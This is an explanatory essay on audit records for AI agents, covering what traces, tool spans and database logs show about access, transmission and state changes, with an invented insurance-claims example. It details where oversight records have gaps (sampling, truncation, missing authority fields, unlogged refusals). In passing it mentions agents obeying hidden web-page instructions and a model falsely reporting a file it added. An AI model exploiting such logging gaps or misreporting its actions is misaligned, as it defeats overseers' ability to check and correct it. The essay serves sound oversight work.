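# Audit records of what an AI agent accessed, transmitted and changed

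## Who asks what an agent did, and what is there to look at?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools that read or change other systems. Coding agents edit files and run tests, browser agents fill in forms, and service agents change bookings. Nobody approves every step, which is much of the reason for using an agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the checking moves into the software around the agent, particularly into whatever evidence that software keeps.

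An audit record is meant to let someone who was not present establish what happened, who did it and under what authority. That person might be an auditor with a list of controls to test or a customer with a complaint. Both usually ask which data the agent accessed, what it sent and to whom, and what it changed. Audit trails are much older than AI, but agents add a split between the model, which chooses an action, and ordinary software, which carries it out. As a result, one action can leave entries in several places or in only one.

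### What one run leaves behind

The model reaches a database or a mailbox only through code that the developer runs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. The developer tells the model which operations are available. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one operation and supplies its arguments. The developer's code runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model may then request another. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a refusal or a length limit.

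The harness, which some papers call scaffolding, is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context, executes the tool calls and usually writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single turn of OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation next to the request, with the same call identifier on both.

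That pair is about the smallest useful piece of evidence because it links the model's request to the result. The message at the end of the turn, which returns control to the user, is much weaker evidence. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generated that sentence, and a matching file may not exist.

With each new request, Codex sends the model the conversation so far, including tool outputs, so the company that hosts the model also receives whatever the tools returned. When the conversation nears the limit of how much the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This makes the conversation a poor archive, so a lasting record has to come from something that writes entries during the run. Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, possibly several times before the developer's application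 receives a response. For these tools, the developer can log only Anthropic's account of what ran and what came back.

In this invented example, an insurer runs a claims agent on a model that another company hosts. A burst pipe in the flat above has damaged a policyholder's kitchen, and a claims handler passes the case to the agent. The agent searches the customer database, emails a summary to a repair firm, closes the claim and orders a payment to the policyholder. The claim file also holds the name and telephone number of the upstairs neighbour, who has never dealt with the insurer.

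If the insurer's developers have set up tracing, the harness produces a trace of this run, which is a time-ordered record of linked spans. A span is one recorded operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with a start time, an end time and attributes. *Traces*, from the documentation of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for such data, describes how spans are linked. Every span carries its trace's identifier and its own, and every span except the topmost also carries its parent's. In the claims run, the topmost span would cover the whole job, with a span beneath it for each model call and each tool call.

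OpenTelemetry likens spans to structured logs. Developers choose which attributes, or name-value pairs, to attach to each span. In the documentation's shopping cart example, a developer might attach the IDs of the user, the item and the cart. If nobody attaches the recipient of an email, the span for that email will show when it started and ended but not who the email was sent to.

Systems outside the harness can also record what the agent did. The customer database can log the query it received. The mail gateway, the server through which the insurer's outgoing mail passes, can log sender, recipient and time. The claims system may keep a history of each claim's status, and the payment system should have its own entry for the order. An authorization server, which issues the permissions under which software acts, can log the grant, an entry recording who allowed the agent to do what. Each of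 these systems can supply an independent record if neither the agent nor its harness controls it.

The available records are often incomplete, and an agent's actions may leave no record outside the agent's own log, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out. Where other logs do exist, somebody still has to match them up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces this difficulty to audit models that assume one application and one transaction. When several agents share a workflow, finding out who authorized an action means matching logs from separate components that run on different clocks and belong to different organizations.

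### Where the idea of an activity log comes from

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued for logging what agents do, while noting that agents still struggled with some simple tasks. They defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and proposed them alongside agent identifiers (markers showing that an agent took part in an interaction) and real-time monitoring. Monitoring can work without storage, since a filter can block a message without keeping a record of it. Logs help people trace a harm back to its source afterwards.

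Chan and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper that both the deployer (the organisation that operates the agent and serves it to users) and the tool's provider can log the same tool call. They expected the deployer's log to be more useful for understanding how the tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the provider's log to give more insight into the effects of the tool itself. For the insurer, the harness's log may therefore connect the email to the file the agent had just read, while the mail gateway has only the message as it was sent.

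They also acknowledged that a government or a deployer could abuse the information their proposal makes available. If agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents comes close to being information about the people who use them. They proposed limiting access to the minimum that a legitimate purpose requires, in both the number of records and their detail. This seems right, but it leaves open who decides what the minimum is.

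Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, took up what an investigator would need after something had gone wrong. They named activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools:

- The activity log should cover every component of the agent and include the prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning traces, and its outputs, with timestamps and identifiers.
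- Documentation and access cover the exact model and system version and a log of changes to it, plus, in serious cases, access to the system itself so that investigators can re-run the incident.
- Tool information includes how the agent gained access to a tool, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction (the contents of a shopping cart, say).

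Tools are listed separately because an agent's own log can be complete and still lack the fact that matters. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that operates a browser. Its log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

The paper's framework looks for causes, however, which requires more kinds of records than many outsiders need. Reasoning traces help explain why an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page, though the paper acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning does not always match the process behind its output. Somebody who wants to know whether a repair firm received a telephone number needs a record of what the agent sent and to whom, but not its reasoning.

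### The people who ask

Developers consult traces as part of their job, usually soon after the event and with access to the system. The people described below have neither advantage, and one of them has no relationship with the insurer.

| Who asks | A typical question about the claims run | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, who checks that the insurer follows the law and its own rules | Did a person approve the payment before the agent ordered it? | State change, and the authority for it |
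| Data protection officer, who oversees the insurer's handling of personal data | Which customers' files did the search bring back? | Access |
| Auditor, who tests the insurer's statements against evidence | Did the claim really close when the agent reported it closed? | State change |
| Regulator, who supervises the insurer from outside | Which other companies received customer data, and who allowed it? | Transmission, and the authority for it |
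| Customer, here the policyholder | Who looked at my file, when and why? | Access |
| Affected third party, here the neighbour | Does the repair firm now have my telephone number? | Transmission |

Access means that data was returned to the agent or its harness. Permission alone does not count as access, since the claims agent may be allowed to read every file in the database but open only one. Transmission means that data left a stated boundary for a recipient. If the boundary is the insurer, both the repair firm and the company that hosts the model are recipients. A state change is a lasting difference in a system, not the request to make it. For example, if the payment system rejects the agent's order, the agent has requested a payment but none has been made.

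A single tool call can fall under more than one of these headings. The database search is an access, but it also leads to a transmission, because the harness passes the results to the model with its next request. The headings are still useful because the best evidence for each tends to be in a different system: the database for access, the mail gateway for the email, and the claims and payment systems for what changed. Questions of authority arise under all of these headings, and answering them means checking the authorization server or any record of a human approval.

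The policyholder's question has a precedent that did not involve AI. An employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned in 2014 that colleagues had consulted his data several times in the last two months of 2013. In May 2018 he asked the bank who had looked, on exactly which dates and why. The bank refused to identify the employees, arguing that their identities were their own personal data, as SCL's *CJEU says individuals have the right to know when and why* (2023) recounts. The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023) states that every person has the right to know the date of such a consultation and the reasons for it.

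He asked his question more than four years after the event. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar reader for audit records, someone who reconstructs what a system did, potentially long afterwards and with only partial access to it. If an agent had been in the colleagues' place, the answer to "who" would probably need to include the agent, the handler who set it to work, and the insurer that runs it.

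Inside the organisation, much of this work will fall to the data protection officer. The UK Information Commissioner's Office expects that role to become more challenging as organisations experiment with agents, and suggests that they may need a separate system to monitor and interpret the logs, according to a law-firm blog's summary of its views (Data Protection Report, *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications*, 2026).

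No single view of the record will suit all of these people. Shi and DiFranzo think that auditors need the origin of the evidence, the permissions and the version of the policy in force at the time, while an affected third party may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a route to correction. A full trace would give the neighbour the policyholder's private details as well as her own. Shi and DiFranzo therefore propose separate views for separate readers, all tied to the same action identifier and source record. They based this on reasoning, without asking users or affected people what they wanted, so their list of needs is a starting point.

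### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The vocabulary for the rest of the subject comes largely from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its running example resembles the insurer's case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. People then want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

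Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably:

- **Accountability** is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations.
- **Auditability** is a property of the system. It produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
- **Auditing** is the process of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the evidence available.

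The distinction matters in practice because of timing. The insurer can commission an audit at any point after the claim closes, but its system had to be auditable during the run, because nobody can later add a field that wasn't captured. Nian and colleagues further divide auditability into five dimensions. They ask for a record of policy-relevant actions (tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations) but not of the model's internal states.

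*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability more broadly, to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. It recommends that developers log reasoning traces, including the plans that the agent rejected, and provide interfaces that let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. The policyholder might qualify as an end user or an authorised party, but the neighbour does not obviously qualify as either.

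The central claim of *Auditable Agents* is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is hard to dispute, partly because of how the terms are defined. If accountability means that an auditor can reach a verdict from the record, a system without an adequate record cannot be accountable. How much a good record contributes to accountability is more contentious. Shi and DiFranzo use an older sense of accountability, in which an actor must answer to a forum that can question, judge and require correction. A log may be evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it. On that view, the insurer could hold a flawless record of a wrongly closed claim and still not be accountable, if nobody has the duty to reopen the claim.

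They offer some evidence that builders have attended to the record first. Of 63 public documents about agents (46 of them research papers), they found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, and one clearly described a route for challenging an action and getting it reviewed. A single researcher did the primary coding, on a sample chosen for its technical detail, and deployed systems may have controls that no public document mentions. The counts are therefore a fair guide to what people write about agents, but they don't reliably show what companies run. Whatever the counts, an affected person cannot find the procedure for contesting an action without notice of it and an identifier for it. The neighbour, for example, would first have to learn that the email to the repair firm existed.

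## How does an audit record differ from debugging telemetry?

Debugging telemetry is the traces, logs and metrics that developers use to find faults and measure performance. An audit record can start from the same events, but it has to serve people outside the development team. The insurer's developers may well have a trace of the burst-pipe run before anybody outside the company asks about it. Handing over that trace would be the easiest way to answer if the tracing software captured the right things, but developers usually set that software up for debugging.

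### What agent and tool spans hold by default

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are shared names and meanings for attributes, so that one vendor's software can interpret another's traces. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents and tools, but are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. That repository labels them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The old address holds only a notice (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*).

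Two OpenTelemetry documents from April 2026, shortly before the move, define the relevant spans. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent as a whole. Both give every attribute a requirement level. Software records opt-in attributes only if someone turns them on, and should generally record the rest whenever they apply and are available.

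| Span | Normally present | Opt-in only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation | Operation and model provider; the agent's identifier, name, description and version; conversation and data source identifiers; the model requested and the model that answered; settings such as temperature; counts of tokens (units of text); why the model stopped; server address; type of any error | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
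| Tool execution | Operation; the tool's name, description and type; tool call identifier; type of any error | Arguments, result |
| Retrieval from a data source | Operation; data source identifier; provider and model; server address; type of any error | Query text, documents retrieved |

The span for a single model call resembles the agent's span but omits the agent's identity. For the claims run, the insurer would have a good record, by default, of which software ran and how much text it processed. The record would identify the customer database as a data source but omit the search and the files it returned. None of the listed attributes identifies the claims handler who started the agent.

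OpenTelemetry omits content by default for reasons unrelated to audit. It describes instructions, messages and outputs as sensitive and often large, and cites storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. These are good reasons, because recording content by default could expose the neighbour's telephone number to any developer investigating a slow database query.

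A developer can easily turn on tracing and leave content capture off without thinking about it. The database company Greptime (2026) shows one line of code that makes OpenAI's Python library produce spans, and notes that capturing prompts and replies requires a separate, explicit step. Wang describes content capture as opt-in in the new repository too. But Redpanda's *How Observability Works*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes a recording mode that keeps full message content unless the customer restricts it to metadata. An auditor therefore needs to know what the capture setting was at the time of the run.

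Even with content capture on, a tool span may omit the tool's arguments and result. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, it contains only the call's identifier and the tool's name, type and operation. The arguments appear in the output of the model call that requested the tool, and the result appears in the input to the next model call. An investigator has to match them using the call identifier. If the claims agent crashed just after sending its email, the trace could contain the request but not the result, because there was no next model call to include it. The examples don't specify the format of output messages for tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers.

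Traces can also differ by format version. OpenTelemetry says that instrumentation, the library code that creates spans automatically, should by default keep producing the older format (1.36 or earlier) if it already did so. An auditor comparing a year of traces may therefore find different names for the same thing.

### The insurer's email as a span

Here is how the claims agent's email to the repair firm might look under the defaults, with invented values:

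```
name                    execute_tool send_email
trace id                9f2c41d07ab84e6f8d13c5e2b7604a91
span id                 5be1a07c93d2f468
parent span id          c20d7e618fa4b935
start                   14:02:11.204 UTC
end                     14:02:11.618 UTC
gen_ai.operation.name   execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name        send_email
gen_ai.tool.type        function
gen_ai.tool.call.id     call_Rk81
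error                   none
```

A developer can learn from this that the agent used its email tool once at this point in the run, that the call took about 0.4 seconds, and that the tool reported no error. The parent identifier shows where the call fits in the wider job. That may be enough for a compliance officer who only wants to know whether the agent used email.

The neighbour can't learn from the span whether the repair firm has her telephone number, because the span contains neither a recipient nor a message. A regulator couldn't use it to find out who allowed customer data to leave the company either. "No error" also doesn't prove that the message was delivered, because the function may have handed it to a mail server that later failed to deliver it.

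If the developers had opted in to recording tool arguments, and their instrumentation captured them, the span would include the recipient and the text. That would answer much of the neighbour's question, but it wouldn't show whether the message was delivered or authorised. It would also put her number into the trace store.

### Why debugging telemetry leaves gaps

Most of the differences come from telemetry design choices that make sense for debugging. The table compares typical telemetry practice with what an outside reader would need from an audit record.

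| | Debugging telemetry | Audit record | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs kept | Often a sample | Every run in scope | Faults tend to recur, but a harmful disclosure may happen once |
| Content | Off, summarised or cut short | Details that fix the effect, such as recipient or amount | Storage cost and privacy |
| Retention | Often short | As long as somebody may legitimately ask | Traces lose most of their value once the fault is fixed |
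| Later changes | Accepted, for example to remove personal data | Restricted and detectable | Developers trust their own store |
| Authority | Usually missing | Who allowed the action, and under which policy | Developers often know this already |
| Unsuccessful steps | Errors, but often not refusals | Errors and refusals | A control that blocks an action is working properly |
| If logging fails | The agent carries on | Some actions may have to wait | Developers put availability first |
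| Format | Nested spans with machine identifiers | Terms an outsider can follow | Developers have software for viewing traces |

**Sampling.** Traces from a busy system take up a lot of space, so a team may keep only a random sample of them. If the claims agent completes 1,000 runs in a month and the tracing software keeps each with a probability of 10%, about 100 remain. When a customer asks whether the agent ever opened his file, an engineer may search those runs and find nothing, but the agent could have opened it in one of the discarded runs.

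If the agent opened the file in exactly one run, there was a 90% chance that the software discarded that run. The engineer should therefore expect an empty search whether the agent opened the file once or never. An auditor who started with even odds between "never" and "once" should now put the probability of "once" at 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%, only slightly less than before the search.

More generally, if the agent opened the file in *k* runs, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.9 to the power *k*. That is 59% for five runs, and it doesn't fall below 5% until the agent has opened the file in 29 runs. The same sampling works well for a developer, because a fault that affects 50 of the 1,000 runs has only about a 0.5% chance of being missed.

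A sampled trace can prove that the agent opened a file if the span identifies the file, but a missing trace can't prove that the agent didn't open it. Keeping every run would remove the gaps caused by sampling, but the default spans still wouldn't identify files, and some tool calls might have no span at all. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand where automatic instrumentation doesn't reach.

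Smarter sampling can still discard records that an audit needs. Software that decides whether to keep a tool span when it starts cannot yet know whether the call will fail. The conventions list only the operation name among the attributes that should be available at that point, so the software may not have other details, such as the amount of a payment. Some teams decide after the run has finished and keep runs that were slow or produced errors, but this would miss an improper disclosure that finished at normal speed without errors.

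**Summaries and truncation.** A shortened record can be enough to find a bug and still lose the fact an outsider needs. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, offer a useful example because they present their logging framework as a basis for security and accountability as well as debugging. It is a Python package that adds recording to an agent as it runs, without changes to the agent's own code. It records three "surfaces":

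- The operational surface covers the agent's own methods, the named functions in its code. A wrapper around each method writes an event when it starts and another when it completes or fails, with the duration.
- The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning or plan that the model writes out.
- The contextual surface covers outside systems, such as web services, databases and files.

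The records of plans, methods and database queries share identifiers and a timestamp format, so an investigator can connect a plan to the method that followed and the query beneath it. The start event is also useful for audit because, if the software crashes partway through a payment, an investigator can find the interruption by looking for a start with no matching end.

But the operational events hold summaries of the arguments and results. For an SQL database, the contextual span holds the query's structure and the number of rows returned. For the insurer, that might be a search of the claims table that returned 14 rows. A developer could use the count to spot a search that had returned 14,000 rows by mistake, but the data protection officer needs to know whose 14 files they were and could not find that out from the count.

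AgentTrace is also designed so that a failure in logging or export never blocks the agent. This is the right choice for debugging, since a broken log shouldn't stop an insurer's agent from paying claims. But it also means that a payment can go through with no audit record, and an insurer might reasonably prefer to hold large payments until they can be recorded. AlSayyad and colleagues report no measurements of overhead or of how well anyone could reconstruct a run, so their paper is better evidence of how such a system can work than of its performance.

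Truncation is a simpler form of the same problem. OpenTelemetry warns that message content may exceed the size limits of trace storage, and it lets instrumentation offer an option to shorten individual messages. If the neighbour's number came at the end of a long email, a shortened copy could leave it out and still look normal.

**Retention and later changes.** The conventions specify the format of the data but not how it is stored. As Wang points out, the operator and its storage provider remain responsible for retention, access and redaction. Once developers have fixed a fault, they have little reason to keep paying to store the trace. Most debugging data would have been deleted before the Pankki S customer asked about events from four years earlier. Statutory retention periods are often longer than developers would choose. In Redpanda's product, customers cannot change the trace store's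 preset retention policy, and deleting the store permanently deletes its traces.

Telemetry software also changes data on purpose. OpenTelemetry describes an optional hook, which is application code that processes content before the instrumentation records it. The hook should be able to modify both the messages and the span. The insurer could use it to remove telephone numbers, but the conventions define no attribute to mark the change. A later reader may therefore not know whether a number was missing from the email or only from the trace. Ordinary trace formats also don't protect against deliberate tampering.

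Somebody debugging the claims agent usually knows who started the run and what the agent was supposed to do, but an outsider often knows neither, so an audit record needs to include both. A commentary by the company TinyFish points out that the OpenTelemetry conventions have no attribute for whether a tool call was permitted by policy, approved by a person or within a stated scope. The agent's identifier and version show which software ran, but not who delegated the job to it.

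This gap in the shared vocabulary doesn't prevent anyone from recording authority. The insurer's developers could add their own "approved_by" attribute, but they would have to explain to each auditor what it meant, including whether it recorded approval of that particular payment or of payments in general.

Blocked steps are harder to find in debugging telemetry than failed ones. An operation that ends in an error should carry an error type, although the opt-in result attribute applies only when the tool succeeds. But if a permission check stops the claims agent's payment before the payment tool starts, there may be no tool span, because no tool ran. The model's request for the payment might still be recorded in its output message if content capture was on.

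Developers can often do without records of blocked attempts, but an auditor testing the insurer's payment limit wants to see the payments it stopped. Without those records, a month with no excessive payments could mean that the limit worked or that the agent never tried to exceed it. Redpanda's separate audit log records the outcome as allowed, masked, partial or denied, along with the policies that decided it.

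**Format.** Redpanda's sample tool span gives its start time as a 19-digit number of nanoseconds and includes three hexadecimal identifiers and the name of the software layer that wrote it. A developer would open it in a viewer that draws a timeline. Sending the policyholder the raw data would technically disclose it, but she would probably need someone to explain it.

### What the audit of 63 public documents found

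Shi and DiFranzo's study of 63 public documents suggests that the lack of authority fields is not limited to one unfinished format, although the study examines descriptions of agents and not their logs. A document qualified if it described a system that could do more than generate a single piece of text, showed at least one mechanism connecting the model to its actions, and gave enough detail to assess at least two functions.

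For each document in this hand-picked sample, the coder rated every function as clearly present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable.

| Function | Clearly present | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (the tools and systems through which the agent acts) | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| Independent validators | 4 | 36 |
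| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| Contestability (a way to challenge an action and obtain review) | 1 | 28 |

The coding rules account for some of the contrast in the left-hand column. A general promise of a "human in the loop" counted as partial unless the document made clear when the person intervened and for which actions. If partial cases are included, 60 documents described traces, 46 described checkpoints and 29 described contestability, so the gap is smaller but still large. The figure for tool mediation also partly reflects the entry rule, which excluded documents with no mechanism between the model and its actions.

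Two checks by Shi and DiFranzo gave similar results. Of the 46 research papers, 28 clearly described traces and 5 clearly described checkpoints, compared with 9 and 1 of the 17 other sources. A keyword search found language about tools and actions more often than language about checkpoints, rollback or appeals, with mean hit rates of 0.49 and 0.11. The search isn't an independent test, because its terms came from the study's own codebook. Neither check can reveal checkpoints that a company has never written about.

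The study supports only the fairly modest claim that people who publish material about agents describe what agents do much more fully than how anyone authorises, checks or reverses it. Only 17 documents clearly set out the limits of an agent's authority. Shi and DiFranzo also observe that a tool history may show that a message was sent, but not which user request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data. The insurer's email span has the same weakness.

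### One pipeline or two?

An organisation can close these gaps either by enriching its traces and giving each reader a different view of them, or by building a separate pipeline for audit records.

Shi and DiFranzo's separate views all draw on a common record. Their best argument for this is that it ties later explanations to the underlying event. The neighbour's and the auditor's versions of the email would come from the same entry, so the insurer couldn't quietly give them conflicting accounts. Developers would also need to maintain only one set of instrumentation.

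However, the common record has to satisfy its most demanding reader. If an auditor needs every run kept for several years, the insurer has to store them all, including personal data that developers never needed. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to people with no reason to see them, and they call for role-based access and retention rules. Those rules are harder to enforce when everything is in one store that developers use daily.

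Redpanda's product instead separates traces, which it calls transcripts, from audit logs, and gives them different formats, storage and permissions. The audit log identifies the accountable user and, where available, the agent that acted for them. The documentation directs readers to the audit log for questions of access and accountability, and to transcripts for timing, errors and the agent's individual steps.

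*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building a similar separation into the architecture. Policy-relevant interactions pass through an "agent mesh", a layer between agents and the tools, data and other agents they use. The mesh enforces the application's rules and produces audit events. The component that refuses a payment is well placed to record the refusal, and it doesn't depend on the agent to report its own behaviour. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype that demonstrates some of the design's mechanisms.

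A second pipeline costs money to build and run, and someone has to reconcile two records that may conflict. The audit log alone may not be enough to explain why an action happened, and Redpanda accepts that an investigation may need both the log and the telemetry. A separate audit log may also be incomplete. In Redpanda's product, audit recording has to be enabled for a deployment, and the log may truncate or omit captured data.

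The disagreement seems to be mainly about what happens to events after they are captured. TinyFish similarly says that debugging and accountability use the same underlying data but need different things from it. The software could serve both by capturing each action once, before any sampling, and sending it to two stores. The trace store could keep a tenth of the runs for a few weeks, without message content. The audit store could keep an entry for every action in scope, including refusals and approvals, for longer and with stricter access. Entries for the same action would share an identifier across the two stores.

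OpenTelemetry already has part of this. For production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, it recommends storing content externally, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. An optional hook can upload the content, and the instrumentation should call it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The insurer could therefore discard 90% of its traces and still keep the content of every model call that its instrumentation covers.

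That would still fall short of an audit record, because the hook receives only the instructions, inputs and outputs of model calls. A human approval or a refused payment would have to be recorded by something else. A common way of recording the references is also still a "TODO" in the April text. If the sampler drops the span, the trace store has no reference, so the audit store has to hold the identifiers itself.

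For most of what the claims agent does, capturing events at one point and keeping separate audit and debugging stores seems better. The insurer doesn't have to build everything twice, and developers don't have to keep personal data just for an auditor. Payments are probably an exception, because an action missed at the shared capture point is missing from both stores. For payments, the insurer would do better to have the payment system write its own entry as well, even though this means matching the two entries.

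## What must the record hold to show which data the agent accessed?

Keeping an entry for every action helps only if each entry has the right fields. For data access, the insurer first has to settle what "accessed" means, because people use the word for at least five different facts. A customer who asks whether the claims agent accessed his file could mean any of these:

1. The agent could read the file. The authorization server's grant and the database's own access rules show this, provided that they are the ones in force on the day of the run.
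2. The agent tried to read it. The model's tool call shows what the model asked for, and the database's query log shows what request arrived. Refused requests count as attempts too.
3. The agent's software received it. The database can log which records it returned, and the harness can log what came back.
4. The model received it. The harness gives the model a context, meaning the text and images that accompany each request. A copy of the context, or a list of what went into it, shows which parts of the file were included.
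5. The agent used it in an output, such as an email or a decision. No log entry shows this directly.

By default, "accessed" means that the agent's software received the data, since by then the data has left the system that was protecting it. But anyone reporting what the agent accessed should specify which meaning they are using.

According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a fault in early 2026 led Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to summarise emails whose "confidential" labels should have prevented this. Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true, but it concerns what users were allowed to read, not whether Copilot had processed the confidential emails.

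General guidance can blur the same distinction. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of corporate security, puts the data, systems and tools that the model accessed on a single line in its list of fields, so a developer following it could reasonably log any of several things.

Use is the hardest of the five to establish. If the agent's email contains the neighbour's telephone number, and that number appeared nowhere in the context except the claim file, an auditor can infer that the agent used the file. If the claims handler had also typed the number into the instructions, the match is much weaker evidence. Showing that the agent didn't use something is harder still, because a detail in the file might have affected its decision to close the claim without appearing in anything it wrote.

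As Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the latter. She could run the agent again without a particular file and see whether the decision changes. But a model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so she would need many runs, and these would show how the agent tends to behave, not what happened in the original run. The record can at least rule out any file whose contents never reached the model by any route.

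### The fields an access entry needs

A log can include an action but lack the details needed to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call recorded without its arguments or the data it returned. They measure coverage as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity as the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. If the insurer logs all 200 searches made in a day but captures only three of the seven required fields for each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is about 43%.

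Every audit entry needs a time, an identifier for the run, and the identities of the agent and the person it acted for. These seven fields are the ones particular to access:

| Field | Why the record needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource and version | Files change after the agent reads them | The claim file no longer contains the neighbour's number, and nobody can tell whether it did at the time |
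| Operation | Listing, searching and opening files reveal different things | The agent touched a folder, but it may only have seen the file names |
| Query arguments, including sort order and row limit | They show what the agent asked for | A lookup of one policyholder resembles a trawl through a whole postcode |
| Identifiers of the items returned, or at least a count | Identifiers connect a search to individual files | A customer learns that the search returned 50 rows, but not whether his was among them |
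| Data class, such as contact or health data | Many rules apply only to certain kinds of data | A compliance officer can't test a rule about health data |
| People concerned | A file may mention people other than the customer | A search under the neighbour's name finds nothing |
| Outcome, including denied and partial reads | A request may fail, or the database may hide some columns | A refused search looks like a successful one |

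None of these fields requires a copy of the file's contents.

More entries can't make up for a missing field. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field, and none of the entries that could help decide the policy contains it, the policy is undecidable from that record, meaning that the record fits both compliance and violation. One of their sample rules forbids an external network call after access to a certain class of data unless the system has first sanitised the data. Even if the insurer logged a million reads and a million network calls, nobody could check whether the agent had followed this rule unless the record included the data class.

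They acknowledge that this isn't a deep result. It also applies to the record as it stands, which an auditor may be able to supplement. If the log identifies each file and its version, and the insurer keeps a dated history of how it classified its files, the auditor can look up each file's class afterwards. Identifiers and versions are therefore probably the most valuable fields on the list.

Recording which people the data concerns is harder. Finding every name in a scanned letter takes work, and a log listing everyone mentioned in every file would itself be a sensitive index of people. For letters and other free text, the insurer might do better to keep the version the agent read and search it only when somebody asks.

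### One search with several correct answers

Suppose the claims agent searches for earlier water damage in the policyholder's postcode. The search matches 214 rows, but the claims database limits the size of results and returns 50 rows about 38 customers. The harness then shortens the result to fit its own limit, and 30 rows about 24 customers reach the model. In its reply to the claims handler, the agent cites earlier claims by two of those customers.

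| Question | Correct answer | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data could the agent read? | Every customer covered by its permission | The grant and the database's access rules on that day |
| Whose data did the search match? | Between 38 and 202 customers, in 214 rows | The query, repeated on a copy of the database from that moment if one exists |
| Whose data did the agent's software receive? | 38 customers, in 50 rows | The identifiers of the rows returned |
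| Whose data reached the model? | 24 customers, in 30 rows | The model's input, or the harness's note of what it cut |
| Whose data did the agent use? | At least 2 customers and at most 24 | The reply, compared with the model's input |

The number of matched customers could be anywhere from 38 to 202 because the database didn't return 164 of the rows. Those rows might all belong to the same 38 customers, or each might belong to a different new customer (38 + 164 = 202). The upper limit of 24 customers whose data the agent used assumes that it had no other source of information about the remaining customers.

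The harness received data about 38 customers, but the model, and so the company that hosts it, received data about only 24 of them. The insurer could truthfully tell any of the other 14 that the model never received their file, but not that the agent never accessed it. If an intruder copied the harness's stored results, the insurer would have to count all 38 customers as affected.

If the harness shortens a query result before passing it to the model, the database's log and the model's input will show different row counts, both correct. Unless the harness recorded that it shortened the result, an auditor comparing the two might suspect that somebody had removed entries. The harness should record exactly what it cut, because a character limit can cut a row partway through and leave the model with only part of somebody's record.

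If the database logged only a count of 50 rows, an engineer would have to repeat the query to find out whose they were. But the database might return a different 50 if the query didn't fix the sort order or if the data had changed since. The totals also leave out the neighbour and anyone else who appears in a customer's file but isn't a customer.

The model's input can also change during a run. If the harness shortened the conversation before the agent wrote its email, the model may have had only a summary of the 30 rows when writing it. Evidence of what was in the model's context therefore has to refer to a particular model call.

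### Reads that the database never sees

In that example the agent reads directly from the claims database. It could get the same information by several indirect routes, most of which leave no new entry in the database's log.

A retrieval index is a searchable copy of a set of documents, usually divided into passages. The indexing software may have read the claim files weeks before the agent searches, so the database log records the indexing software's access but not the agent's. The index's log therefore needs to identify each passage it returned and the version of the document the passage came from. Otherwise, a customer whose file the insurer has since corrected can't find out whether the agent relied on the old text.

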